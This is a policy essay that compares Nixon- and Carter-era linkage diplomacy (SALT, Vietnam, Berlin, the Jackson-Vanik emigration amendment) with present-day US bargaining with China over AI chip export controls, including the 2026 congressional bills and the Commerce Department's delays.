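Washington asked for progress on Vietnam and the Middle East and offered a date for arms talks (SALT) in return. Moscow did respond on the Middle East, but mostly by holding talks it already wanted. Dobrynin and Joseph Sisco, a senior State Department official, met seven times between 18 March and 11 April 1969 to discuss the terms of an Arab–Israeli peace. But Soviet diplomats had given the Americans a peace plan in December, before Nixon took office, and Kissinger noted in February that it was the Soviets who had kept pushing for such a dialogue. The Soviets may also have hoped to improve the prospects for SALT, since Sedov asked Kissinger whether the plan would count as a sign of good faith.

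The administration did not hold out for more. In early May, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, told Dobrynin on instructions from Washington that the Americans hoped to discuss a date and place for SALT before Rogers left for the Far East. In June Washington proposed to begin that summer, but Moscow took until October to accept. The formal negotiations began in Helsinki on 17 November, according to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, a study based on Nixon's secret recordings. The war in Vietnam was still going on, and there was no settlement in the Middle East.

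Linkage explains only part of this delay. A briefing paper that Nixon's transition staff wrote on 14 January, six days before he took office, had already recommended waiting, because the new administration needed to work out its own position and consult its European allies, particularly West Germany. After June, the delay came from Moscow, which was slow to answer. If Nixon expected Soviet leaders to make concessions in return for an early start, their slow answer suggests they did not value one very highly.

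### Vietnam

The clearest attempt at linkage came on 14 April 1969. Kissinger showed Dobrynin talking points that Nixon had initialled, and read them aloud while Dobrynin took notes. They described a settlement in Vietnam as "the key to everything". Nixon was ready to begin SALT, to leave the status quo in Europe alone and to consider a summit. Nixon had also added by hand on Kissinger's covering note that he was willing to discuss a broad relaxation of trade restrictions.

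In exchange, Moscow was to arrange for an American envoy to meet a North Vietnamese negotiator outside the slow official talks in Paris. The two would agree in principle on a ceasefire, the withdrawal of all outside forces, a political role for the communist-led National Liberation Front and a separate South Vietnam for at least five years. The draft gave the effort six weeks, but Nixon wrote on it that two months was more realistic. The whole process was to finish by the end of August. If it failed, the outlook for better relations would be "seriously jeopardized".

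Dobrynin asked whether this meant that, without a settlement, the Americans would stop discussing the Middle East and stay out of SALT. Kissinger said they would keep talking but would take measures that might create "a complicated situation". Dobrynin asked whether Soviet ships might be affected, and Kissinger said only that many measures were under study. This was the second time in two months that an American had softened the condition when Dobrynin asked what it was.

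Dobrynin promised to send the proposal to Hanoi within 24 hours but could not guarantee a reply. He said Moscow might recommend steps to the North Vietnamese but would never threaten to cut off their supplies, because China was already accusing the Soviets of betraying them. He had a motive to play down Soviet influence, but American intelligence agencies had reached a similar view on their own. In an estimate of 27 February, they predicted that Moscow would want the negotiations to succeed but would not help in ways that harmed its future relations with Hanoi.

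August passed without a settlement, and the United States signed a peace agreement with North Vietnam only in January 1973. The link failed because pressing Hanoi would have weakened Moscow's standing among communist governments while it was competing with China for their loyalty, and SALT was too small a reward for that. Moscow could also reasonably expect to get SALT anyway, as it did in November 1969.

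### Berlin and the West German treaties

West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, so the Soviets and East Germans could always put pressure on the city by interfering with its road and rail links. The administration expected the first trouble there over a West German assembly that was to meet in the city on 5 March 1969 to elect the country's president. Nixon and Kissinger both warned that a crisis would damage relations. The assembly met, and nobody blocked the access routes. But the same assembly had met in Berlin in 1954, 1959 and 1964 without incident, so the calm is weak evidence that the warnings worked.

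The more important bargain began with the West Germans. Moscow wanted Western governments to accept the borders and divisions that the Second World War had left in Europe, and in August 1970 West Germany's Chancellor, Willy Brandt, signed a treaty accepting them. His government then made ratification depend on a satisfactory agreement over Berlin. In September 1971 the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union reached an agreement in which Moscow accepted responsibility for unimpeded traffic to the city. The Soviets responded with counter-linkage, refusing to let the Berlin agreement take effect until the West German parliament ratified Brandt's treaty. Parliament ratified it in May 1972, and the Berlin agreement came into force a few weeks later.

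Linkage explains this outcome well. Each side wanted something that only the other could provide, and neither could get it until the other was ready to deliver. The two subjects were also connected, because a general acceptance of the postwar order in Germany would have meant little to Bonn if Berlin had remained open to pressure. But Bonn deserves most of the credit for the link.

In early 1971, Garrity and Mahan write, Kissinger assumed that Moscow's eagerness for a Berlin agreement gave Washington leverage in the SALT negotiations. He was prepared to hold up the Berlin talks to use that leverage, even if the delay brought down Brandt's government in West Germany, a US ally.

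### Missiles and missile defences

The most successful American link of these years was within SALT, between limits on missile defences and limits on long-range missiles. The United States was planning a missile-defence system called Safeguard. The Soviets wanted to limit such systems, but they were building long-range missiles quickly and preferred to leave limits on those for later. In a note to Nixon in February 1969 they had accepted that limits should cover both, but in December 1970 they proposed an agreement on defences alone. Some American officials supported this because they thought neither country would need more missiles once it no longer had to overwhelm the other's defences.

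Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking limits on missile defences to limits on offensive missiles. On 9 January 1971, in a meeting that he and Nixon kept secret from the rest of the government, Kissinger offered Dobrynin a treaty on defences if Moscow would also stop building new land-based missiles. Dobrynin confirmed in February that Moscow agreed in principle. The Kremlin settled the main terms in late April, and the two governments announced the deal on 20 May. A year later they signed a permanent treaty limiting defences and a five-year freeze on certain offensive weapons.

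Kissinger did not get everything he wanted. The freeze on offensive missiles was temporary, while the limit on missile defences, which Moscow wanted more, was permanent. Nixon also thought Moscow had other reasons to agree, as the Soviet economy and fear of China made a deal attractive to its civilian leaders. Still, the Soviets had asked for a limit on defences, the Americans had refused to agree to one without a limit on offensive missiles, and the final agreements contained both.

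The threat to build Safeguard worked only while the Soviets believed that the Americans would carry it out. Many in Congress opposed the programme. Nixon lobbied senators to keep it, telling them that ending it would weaken his bargaining position in SALT. He also insisted that the White House suppress any story that he doubted the system would work.

### The Moscow summit, trade and grain

The confrontations between the two governments by 1972 that Kissinger lists in his *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* include a Syrian invasion of Jordan with Soviet arms, the construction of a Soviet submarine base in Cuba, and a war between India and Pakistan in which Washington and Moscow backed opposite sides. SALT continued through all of them. The administration either judged these episodes too minor to trigger the link or wanted the talks too much to interrupt them. Either way, Soviet leaders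 could conclude that their conduct elsewhere would rarely lead Washington to break off the arms talks.

That spring North Vietnam, also using Soviet arms, launched a huge offensive against the South. Nixon resumed the bombing of the North and mined its harbours only weeks before he was due in Moscow. Kissinger writes that these actions threatened everything he and Dobrynin had built. Soviet leaders could have cancelled the summit, but they received Nixon in May and signed the SALT agreements.

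Supporters of linkage can read the summit's survival as the policy's best result. On their account, Moscow had so much to gain from good relations with Washington that it put up with an attack on an ally. A quarrel would have been especially damaging because the West German parliament was about to vote on Brandt's treaty and Nixon had visited Beijing in February. But the prospect of better relations had not stopped Moscow from arming the offensive, and Dobrynin had told Kissinger in April 1969 that his government wanted to go on negotiating whatever happened in Vietnam. This supports another reading, in which the summit survived because Moscow kept the war and the talks separate, which Nixon had set out to prevent.

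After the summit, in July 1972, the United States offered credit for Soviet purchases of at least $750 million of American grain over three years. Following a poor harvest, Soviet buyers bought so much wheat so quickly that food prices rose in the United States. A trade agreement in October settled Soviet debts from the Second World War and promised lower American tariffs, which Congress had to approve. It is hard to name a concession the Soviet Union made in return for the grain. American farmers wanted to sell, so the administration would have faced complaints at home if it had held the grain back to punish Moscow.

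### Critics of linkage

Over lunch on 7 February 1969, before the policy had properly begun, Thompson urged Kissinger, and then Nixon, not to tie the start of SALT to political concessions, because doing so might backfire. Opponents of linkage who contributed to the paper of 18 February gave three reasons. Both countries would benefit from limits on nuclear weapons, so Soviet leaders were unlikely to make concessions just to start talks. Some of those leaders opposed the talks and would present American conditions as blackmail. And the United States was ahead, so an early freeze would have preserved its lead.

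The Soviet build-up supports the last point. By early 1971 Kissinger was telling Nixon that the new Soviet deployments were "scary". But linkage had delayed the talks by a few months at most, and starting them earlier would not necessarily have led to an earlier agreement.

In answer to the larger argument, Kissinger held that political conflicts cause wars, and that weapons rarely do while the two sides are roughly balanced. Supporters of linkage pointed out in the same paper that the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests had not kept the Soviets out of Vietnam. An arms agreement signed in a calm year could also be worthless in a crisis. President Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II, the next treaty, from the Senate's consideration after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. That supports the observation that arms control and Soviet conduct were linked, but it does not show that Washington could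 have obtained better Soviet behaviour by making SALT conditional.

Nixon sometimes sounded like the opponents of linkage. Before the arms talks began, he wrote in his *Letter From President Nixon* to Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, that any arrangement had to preserve or improve the country's security, a test that had nothing to do with Vietnam. After the talks started, he expressed the hope, in the *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT)* passage of his public report on foreign policy, that an agreement would "influence attitudes toward other issues". Opponents of linkage had given the same reason for starting with arms control.

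Smith's complaint was mainly about the way Kissinger negotiated. In his book *Doubletalk*, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger’s Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, he wrote that the White House kept the delegates uninformed and ignored their expertise. At the end, Kissinger faced the Soviet leadership in Moscow without the delegation, without technical experts and, at key moments, without an American interpreter. This matters for linkage because a government can trade missiles against Berlin only if one office controls both negotiations, and the people who know most about missiles then lose control of the terms.

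Kissinger could reply that the experts would never have linked anything. He and Nixon believed that officials leaked and resisted, and that advocates of compromise would give away too much if the White House did not act first. The secret channel produced the breakthrough of 1971, but it also let Moscow play two American negotiators against each other. Nixon and Kissinger believed that at least once the Soviets formally proposed to Smith's delegation in Vienna something Kissinger had already rejected in private.

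Hardt (1984), in *The Prophet as Statesman*, criticized the scheme's ambition, arguing that fitting every event into a single framework makes a statesman overlook what is distinctive about each. The Vietnam proposal is an example, because Kissinger treated Hanoi's war as something Moscow could settle. Hardt also thought that Kissinger neglected the limits that American politics sets on foreign policy. Drawing on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, he contrasted Kissinger with President Dwight Eisenhower, who had kept the costs of the Cold War within what he thought the country could bear.

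Kissinger had anticipated the first point years earlier as an academic, when he argued that officials without a framework treat each problem as an isolated case and end up with a string of improvised decisions. On domestic politics, he blamed others. He complained in Time that his opponents had taken up linkage themselves by tying lower tariffs to Soviet emigration, and that they and the Watergate scandal had destroyed the carrot without giving him a bigger stick. That defence concedes much of Hardt's case, because Kissinger did not fully control an inducement that Congress could remove.

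The historian Raymond Garthoff questioned whether the two sides had ever agreed on what they were exchanging. Stackhouse (2013), in *Détente or Razryadka?*, quotes his judgement that détente, the American name for the easing of tensions in the 1970s, "was not a clearly defined concept held in common". The Russian word *razryadka* meant only a relaxation of tension. Stackhouse argues that Americans also expected the Soviet Union to stop interfering in developing countries and to respect human rights, while the Soviets thought they had agreed to arms control, trade and recognition as an equal power. The leaders signed a statement of principles at the Moscow summit that rejected the pursuit of one-sided advantage but did not define it.

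Kissinger told Nixon in February 1969 that Soviet leaders, with their Marxist training, would have little difficulty grasping linkage. He was probably right, since they used it themselves over Berlin. But they never accepted that American trade or arms talks obliged them to abandon their allies, so American officials saw each new crisis as a breach, while Soviet leaders saw it as ordinary competition.

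### How far SALT resembles chips

SALT limited both countries' weapons, and both wanted it. Whenever Nixon withheld the talks, he was also withholding something he wanted, and Moscow could wait for him to change his mind. An export licence for AI chips is different because only one side gives anything up. If American officials believe that the chips strengthen a military rival, they lose little beyond sales by refusing a licence, and Beijing has good reason to believe that they will go on refusing. That makes the threat more credible than Nixon's was. It would be less credible if Washington adopted Howard Lutnick's argument that selling the chips is good for the United States in any case, because American officials would then be withholding something they wanted to give, as Nixon was with SALT.

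The grain sales are a closer match to chip exports, because the United States could also grant or withhold them on its own and American sellers were eager for the business. But a country eats its grain within a year or so and has to buy more, which gives the seller a new chance to withhold it, while an AI chip keeps working for years. Under the missile limits, each side could also respond to a violation by building weapons of its own, a safeguard that neither grain nor chip sales offer.

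Nixon's failure over Vietnam is a poor guide to whether trading chips for rare earths would work. Moscow could not make Hanoi cooperate, whereas Beijing itself decides whether magnets leave China and how many aircraft it sends towards Taiwan. The failure would be more relevant if Washington offered chips in return for Chinese pressure on North Korea or Russia, which have their own interests and could refuse.

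The Safeguard system also resembles the chip controls in that Nixon built it partly to bargain with it. He tried to keep Moscow from hearing him doubt its value. American officials gave up that advantage when they called the H20 ban a bargaining chip, because a Chinese negotiator who believed them would have little reason to concede much to get the next ban lifted.

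## Who can promise: legislatures, agencies and companies

In 1972 Nixon promised the Soviet Union lower tariffs, which only Congress could grant. A linked deal is worth no more than what the negotiator can deliver. Each issue he adds brings in more people who can block their part of the package or ask for something in return for approving it. A bargain over tariffs alone needs the consent of whoever controls tariffs. If negotiators add AI chips, they also need the consent of the BIS officials who write the licences, members of Congress who worry about China's military, and the companies that make the chips.

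In the invented exchange of chips for rare earths, the chips were worth 6 to China and the rare earths 3, so Beijing gained 3. If Beijing must deliver the rare earths for certain but expects the chips to arrive only with probability p, the deal is worth 6p − 3 to it, and it refuses unless p is above one half. If the President, Congress and Nvidia must all cooperate, and Beijing gives each an independent 80 per cent chance of doing so, p is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and the deal is worth almost nothing to China. If a fourth body must also agree, with the same odds, p falls to about 0.41 and China does better to refuse.

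People who can block a deal often use that power to add a condition of their own. Congress did this with Nixon's trade agreement.

### The emigration condition

Under the agreement of October 1972, Moscow was to repay $722 million of its wartime debt and get most-favoured-nation status, which meant the same tariffs as most of America's trading partners. On 3 August, during the negotiations, the Soviet government had decreed that citizens with a higher education must pay a "diploma tax" before emigrating. Korey, who took part in the Jewish organisations' campaign, writes in his history *Jackson-Vanik* that the fees were so high that people with advanced degrees could hardly pay them. The tax fell hardest on Soviet Jews, thousands of whom were leaving for Israel.

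On 26 September Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, presented a plan to 120 leaders of Jewish organisations. It would deny most-favoured-nation status, government credits and guarantees to any "nonmarket economy" that refused its citizens the right to emigrate or charged them more than a nominal tax for leaving. Charles Vanik, a Democrat from Ohio, took up the proposal in the House. By March 1973 the amendment had the sponsorship of 75 senators and 272 representatives, a large majority of each chamber. Korey thought the credits mattered more to Moscow than the tariffs, because few Soviet manufactured goods would have found American buyers even at lower tariffs.

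In April 1973 Nixon invited fifteen Jewish leaders to the White House and told them that the amendment would prevent him from keeping a commitment he had made to the Kremlin. The statement they issued afterwards did not mention the amendment. More than a hundred Jewish activists in the Soviet Union then wrote to urge them not to hesitate, and the Jewish organisations publicly renewed their support for the amendment.

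Soviet officials turned to American business. They sent fifteen people to a trade conference attended by 800 businessmen, and in June the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev described the prospects for trade to forty leading industrialists and bankers. The amendment gained sponsors anyway. In September the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov wrote to Congress in its favour. Korey thinks his letter almost cancelled out the companies' lobbying.

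### The compromise and the cap on credits

Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, had to bargain with Jackson as well as with Moscow. According to *Foreign Relations of the United States*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Congress often limited him under President Gerald Ford in a way it had not under Nixon. On 18 October 1974 he wrote to Jackson that the Kremlin had given assurances that it would no longer penalise people who applied to leave and that emigration would rise promptly from its 1973 level, according to the Jewish Virtual Library. In return, Jackson accepted a waiver that let the President suspend the ban for 18 months if he told Congress that he had received such assurances. After that, the President would have to ask for extensions, which either House could refuse.

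The Soviet half of this bargain was weak. The Senate Finance Committee's *Emigration Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* (1974) records Kissinger's testimony of 3 December that Moscow refused to negotiate with another state about its domestic practices. He had therefore passed on "clarifications" from Soviet leaders, and he told the senators, "This is not a formal commitment." Later that month Moscow published an earlier letter from its foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, denying that the Soviet Union had promised anything about the number of emigrants. The State Department replied that Kissinger stood by his own letter.

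Congress then reduced what Moscow would receive. Senator Adlai Stevenson III was angry that Moscow had cheered the Arab oil embargo of 1973, according to the encyclopaedia article *Jackson-Vanik Agreement*. He proposed a limit on lending by the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances purchases of American goods. The final law allowed $300 million over four years unless Congress approved more, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Drive Under Way to Change U.S. Law on Soviet Trade*. The bank had already approved sixteen loans to the Soviet Union, worth $469 million, in about 14 months. The largest, $154 million, was for a truck plant on the Kama River. The cap limited lending to less than a fifth of its earlier pace.

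Even after the Trade Act became law in January 1975, Congress could still block the 1972 trade agreement with Moscow. A document in the Ford Library on bringing the agreement into force lists the papers Ford would have to send to Congress, after which either House would have 90 legislative days to veto it. Ford never got that far, because Moscow cancelled the agreement that month. JTA's *Soviet Government Cancels Trade Agreement with the U.S* reports that Vanik regretted the decision and said Congress could not force credits or tariff status on any nation.

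In 1972 Moscow agreed to pay a debt in exchange for lower tariffs, with the prospect of generous credit. By 1975 it would also have had to be seen to change its emigration policy, in return for very little credit and 18 months of lower tariffs, which Congress could decline to renew.

### What the law did to emigration

Kissinger blamed Congress for the result soon afterwards. In a speech reported in JTA's *Congress Approval of Trade Act, Ex-Im Bank Law Showed It Didn't Understand*, he said it had deprived the United States of its economic levers and "sharply reduced Soviet emigration", while other industrial countries supplied the credit instead. He thought quiet diplomacy had been working. By his account in Time, Moscow had promised to let 45,000 people leave each year, and Jackson then demanded 100,000 and wanted to specify the regions they came from. Kissinger also argued in his memoirs,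 quoted by Korey, that Soviet rulers would see any public foreign demand about their domestic practices as "a direct impairment of their authority".

Jackson first argued from the principle, set out in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, that everyone has the right to leave any country. He reminded the Senate that he would not have been there if Norway, where his parents were born, had restricted emigration as the Soviet Union did. He also had a practical argument for passing a law, since a government can easily take back a concession it has made in private. When Moscow seemed to drop the diploma tax in March 1973, he welcomed the news but kept pressing for the amendment, so that Moscow would not "relapse into the old patterns".

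The Reagan Library's *Soviet Emigration Highlights*, a government paper based on exit visas, gives these totals for Jewish emigration:

| Year | Emigrants |
|---|---|
| 1960s (yearly average) | 900 |
| 1970 | 1,000 |
| 1971 | 14,300 |
| 1972 | 31,300 |
| 1973 | 34,800 |
| 1974 | 20,200 |
| 1975 | 13,200 |

The amendment did not cause the rise, most of which came before Jackson announced his plan. The case that it ended the diploma tax is much stronger. In March 1973, when majorities in both Houses backed the amendment, Soviet officials let 44 graduates leave without paying, and a Soviet journalist with close links to the KGB wrote in an Israeli newspaper that the tax would no longer apply. Treasury Secretary George Shultz had discussed emigration with Brezhnev days earlier, so quiet diplomacy also played a part, but Shultz could point to a Congress that was ready to act.

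Kissinger's charge that the law cut emigration is weaker than he made it sound. Emigration fell by 42 per cent in 1974, before the law existed and while he was negotiating the assurances. Moscow may have been reacting to the bill, to the quarrels that followed the 1973 war in the Middle East, or to both. The law and the cancelled agreement could explain only the further fall of 35 per cent in 1975. The credit cap may also have contributed to that fall, since it took effect at almost the same time. JTA's *Jewish Leaders Dismayed* reports that Jewish leaders named the cap among the likely reasons for Moscow's decision.

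Emigration later recovered even though the law remained in force and Moscow received no trade benefits. About 250,000 Jews left the Soviet Union between 1970 and 1980, which implies about 27,000 a year over the last five years of that period. Emigration peaked at about 51,000 in 1979. Overall US-Soviet relations seem to have mattered more than the tariff. The law helped end a tax but also contributed to the loss of a trade agreement.

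### What a President can trade without Congress

Unlike Nixon, Trump can deliver what he offers without a vote in Congress, because the executive can change the chip controls and issue licences on its own. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive restrict exports to protect national security or to further foreign policy, and the second purpose is broad enough to cover a bargain with Beijing.

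As Just Security explains, the Act forbids fees for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration's demand for a share of Nvidia's and AMD's revenue from China is therefore open to challenge on both grounds. Just Security advises the administration to ask Congress to amend the Act if it wants to charge for licences. The companies have the most obvious reason to sue, but they agreed to pay, and they depend on the agency they would be suing.

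The law makes it easier for a President to allow chip exports to China in return for magnets than to sell an American company an export licence. Members of Congress who dislike both practices have to pass a new law to stop them.

### The bills in Congress

The revenue share drew criticism from both parties. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, warned against a precedent that rewards the government for licensing sales, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to "putting a price on our security concerns" (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). In the same article, Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, predicted that resistance from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would discourage further weakening of the controls.

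Congress did not provide that check in 2025. Nvidia, with White House support, got the GAIN AI Act removed from the annual defence bill, and the administration later allowed sales of the H200. Supporters of tighter controls tried again in 2026, using the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
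|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of chips of Nvidia's Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or stock checks for AI chips sold abroad | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
| MATCH Act | Give allies 150 days to match US controls on chipmaking equipment, then apply US controls to their companies | Cleared for the defence bill, not yet law |
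| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips that foreign users reach over the internet | Not among the three cleared bills; the OVERWATCH text covers similar ground |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones | Removed from the defence bill in 2025 |

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defence bill (the NDAA) in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that month that Beijing had condemned the plan to put three chip measures into the bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but only a committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

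On 3 December, Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). In remarks his office released on 6 December, Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the package, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). He cited a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted strict limits on sales of the most advanced chips to China and 36 per cent opposed them.

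Some of the sponsors object to the bargaining itself. In Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, accused Trump of being the first President to negotiate the controls away. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Congress should set the policy by law instead of leaving it to talks with China. A White House spokesman replied that Trump's controls were the most rigorous in modern history.

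The bills would still leave much to the Commerce Department. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved 42–0 in March gives the department a year to act and a choice of methods. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that one method, "periodic" inspections, might give a smuggler time to move the chips before inspectors arrive. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection follows from the bill's wording. Members of Congress who distrust the department's officials would still rely on them to apply the law.

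### Orders that the Commerce Department did not carry out

Even President Trump has had trouble getting the Commerce Department to act. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, reported for Axios that Trump approved measures in May, in August and on 5 November 2026 against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Each time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees export controls, resisted them.

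On 5 November, as a spying scandal around Nvidia was breaking, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, took Bessent's side. Lutnick said he needed to check with the President, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Lutnick warned that the measures would "start a trade war with China". The others answered that China was already doing what he feared. Trump telephoned Elon Musk, who supported them, and then told the group to go ahead. Outside the room, Lutnick offered to draw up options. Six days later the Commerce Department had still not acted.

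The account comes from six unnamed people, and those it quotes most were critical of Lutnick. A Commerce spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted him and would not immediately comment on the rest. BIS issued a new rule on exports through third countries that same month, so the resistance may only have delayed the policy. The months of inaction are harder to dispute than the reported conversations. Anyone in Beijing who read the story would have reason to doubt that the United States would soon carry out a threat to tighten the controls, even one the President backed.

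In May 2025 the department had upset a bargain by acting too quickly. According to Just Security, American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva were completing a deal to lower tariffs and ease China's rare-earth controls when the department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" broke American rules. Chinese officials said the warning undermined the truce. It is unclear whether the American negotiators knew it was coming. They may have promised restraint on behalf of an agency that was planning to act, or they may have known and given Beijing reason to doubt their good faith.

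The division sometimes shifts. Bessent treated chip restrictions as part of the talks with Beijing in 2025, but was pressing for tougher enforcement in 2026.

### What companies can block and deliver

Nvidia lobbies the officials who make the rules as well as Congress. Caputo and Curi write that Jensen Huang, its chief executive, has largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that sales keep China dependent on American chips. At the hearing on 3 December, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, and asked Huang why he now supported it. Huang said he did not recall the comment Banks was referring to.

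In September 2026 other companies joined the effort through the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google. In a letter, the council asked congressional leaders to leave the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill, arguing that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would put off foreign buyers. Roll Call noted that Anthropic, another leading AI developer, had not joined the industry's lobbying.

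These companies have money at stake, which is a reason to give less weight to their arguments about security. But a negotiator needs their cooperation, because a licence allows a sale but doesn't require one. The Commerce Department granted licences for the H200 in May 2026, and in the second quarter Nvidia earned less than 1 per cent of its data-centre revenue from H200 sales in China. Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the chip there. American officials who offer H200 licences are therefore offering something that neither Nvidia nor its Chinese buyers have used much.

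Companies can also weaken a government's refusal to sell chips. *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California server maker. Its Chinese parent, Inspur, has been on the Entity List since 2023, but Aivres is not. Between April 2024 and February 2026 Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to South-East Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The computers ended up serving Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba. Nvidia said it does not support diversion and sells only to well-known partners. While this route stayed open, Chinese companies could use the chips without Beijing conceding anything.

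### A firmer refusal and a weaker offer

That possibility changes the calculation at the start of this section. Let r be the probability that China gets the chips without a deal, because a later official relaxes the ban, a company lobbies successfully or an intermediary gets around the rules. Without a deal, China's expected gain is then 6r instead of zero. It accepts the exchange only if 6p − 3 is greater than 6r, so p − r must be above one half. American credibility therefore depends on Beijing believing both that it will get the chips if it makes the concession and that it will not get them otherwise.

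If p is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the gap is 0.4 and Beijing refuses. A law that makes the ban harder to relax might lower r to 0.1. If the law also makes the President's offer less certain, so that p falls to 0.7, the gap is 0.6 and Beijing accepts. If p falls to 0.5, the gap is 0.4 again and Beijing refuses, as it would have without the law.

Jackson's amendment seems to have helped most while it was still a bill. In March 1973 Soviet leaders could see that they would not get lower tariffs without concessions, and Nixon could still offer to fight the amendment if they gave way. Jewish leaders argued that their support for the amendment strengthened his bargaining position. Once it became law, the short waiver, the vetoes and the credit cap made the American offer less certain and less valuable. Moscow could also borrow elsewhere, and Kissinger had warned the Senate that Western Europe and Japan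 were eager to lend.

For the chips that matter most, the OVERWATCH Act would go further than Jackson did. If it passes in December 2026, the President will be unable to offer Blackwell chips to anyone in China until about the middle of 2028, so p for those chips will be zero and no exchange will be possible. People who think Washington should never trade the controls want this. Biden's refusal to bargain ended when his officials left office, but a statute binds the next President too, for as long as it runs. People who would trade chips for whatever Washington most needs would lose their best offer. They could still offer the H200, unless Congress objected within 30 days, but Chinese companies have bought few of those and have gone to South-East Asia to use Blackwells.

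Congress could instead write into the ban the conditions a country must meet to have it lifted, as Jackson did. The offer would then be in the law itself, so Beijing would not have to trust a single official. But Beijing would have to meet a foreign legislature's terms in public, which Soviet leaders refused to do. The OVERWATCH ban, as Faisal describes it, runs for a minimum period that Beijing could do nothing to shorten.

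## When a quarrel on one issue stops agreement on another

Governments that can keep all their promises may still fail to agree because they have quarreled over another issue. Linkage makes this more likely, since a breach on one issue then ends cooperation on the others, but it can also happen when negotiators try to keep an issue separate. President Jimmy Carter, for example, resisted making SALT II, the treaty meant to follow the missile agreements of 1972, depend on Soviet conduct elsewhere. But a war in East Africa, a Soviet brigade in Cuba and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan all damaged the treaty's prospects, and the Senate never voted on it.

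### The war in the Horn of Africa

Much of the treaty was ready when Carter took office in January 1977. His predecessor Gerald Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had agreed in 1974 to cap each side at 2,400 launchers, of which 1,320 could carry missiles with several warheads. Carter wanted much deeper cuts. He announced his proposals before the Soviets had seen them, according to the historian Matthew Oyos, and Moscow rejected them in March 1977. The two governments took two more years to finish a treaty that resembled the one Ford had left.

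In the meantime Somalia invaded the Ogaden, an Ethiopian region it claimed. Ethiopia's leftist government had just broken with the West, and Somalia had just turned from Moscow to Washington. The Soviet Union armed Ethiopia and sponsored the deployment of Cuban troops to fight there.

Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to send an aircraft carrier to the area. According to extracts from his memoirs in AfriCommons' *Linkage* (2010), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance regarded the war as a local matter that the Somalis had brought on themselves. Defense Secretary Harold Brown objected that if Ethiopia invaded Somalia while the carrier stood by, the world would see that the United States had been bluffing and take its carriers less seriously in the next crisis. Carter did not send the carrier. Brown's objection also applies to a threat to hold up a treaty, since a President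 who wants the treaty may have to choose between losing it and backing down.

In early March 1978, Brzezinski told Carter in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* that the Soviets wanted détente only where it suited them and the right to use force everywhere else. If Washington let them have both, he argued, they would have no incentive to restrain themselves. He suggested suspending some joint programmes, starting with space, and working more closely with China.

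He thought a Soviet success in Ethiopia would strengthen the American right and make any agreement with Moscow, including SALT, harder to defend, so a linkage existed "whether we like it or not". He also thought the Soviets might need SALT more than the Americans did, and that their sensitivity to talk of linkage was a reason to keep talking about it. Nixon and Kissinger had mixed the same two ideas, an observation and a threat. Carter wrote on the memorandum, "I'm concerned, but we mustn't overreact."

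Moscow heard conflicting messages from American officials about whether SALT was linked to the war in Ethiopia. *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1978) records that on 1 March an angry Brzezinski warned Dobrynin that the war could damage relations that year. The next day Vance told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that there was no link between SALT and Ethiopia. Brezhnev still protested against the linkage in a letter to Carter, summarised in the State Department's *Informal Notes on a Meeting*, and accused the Americans of using domestic opposition to SALT to gain an advantage in the talks.

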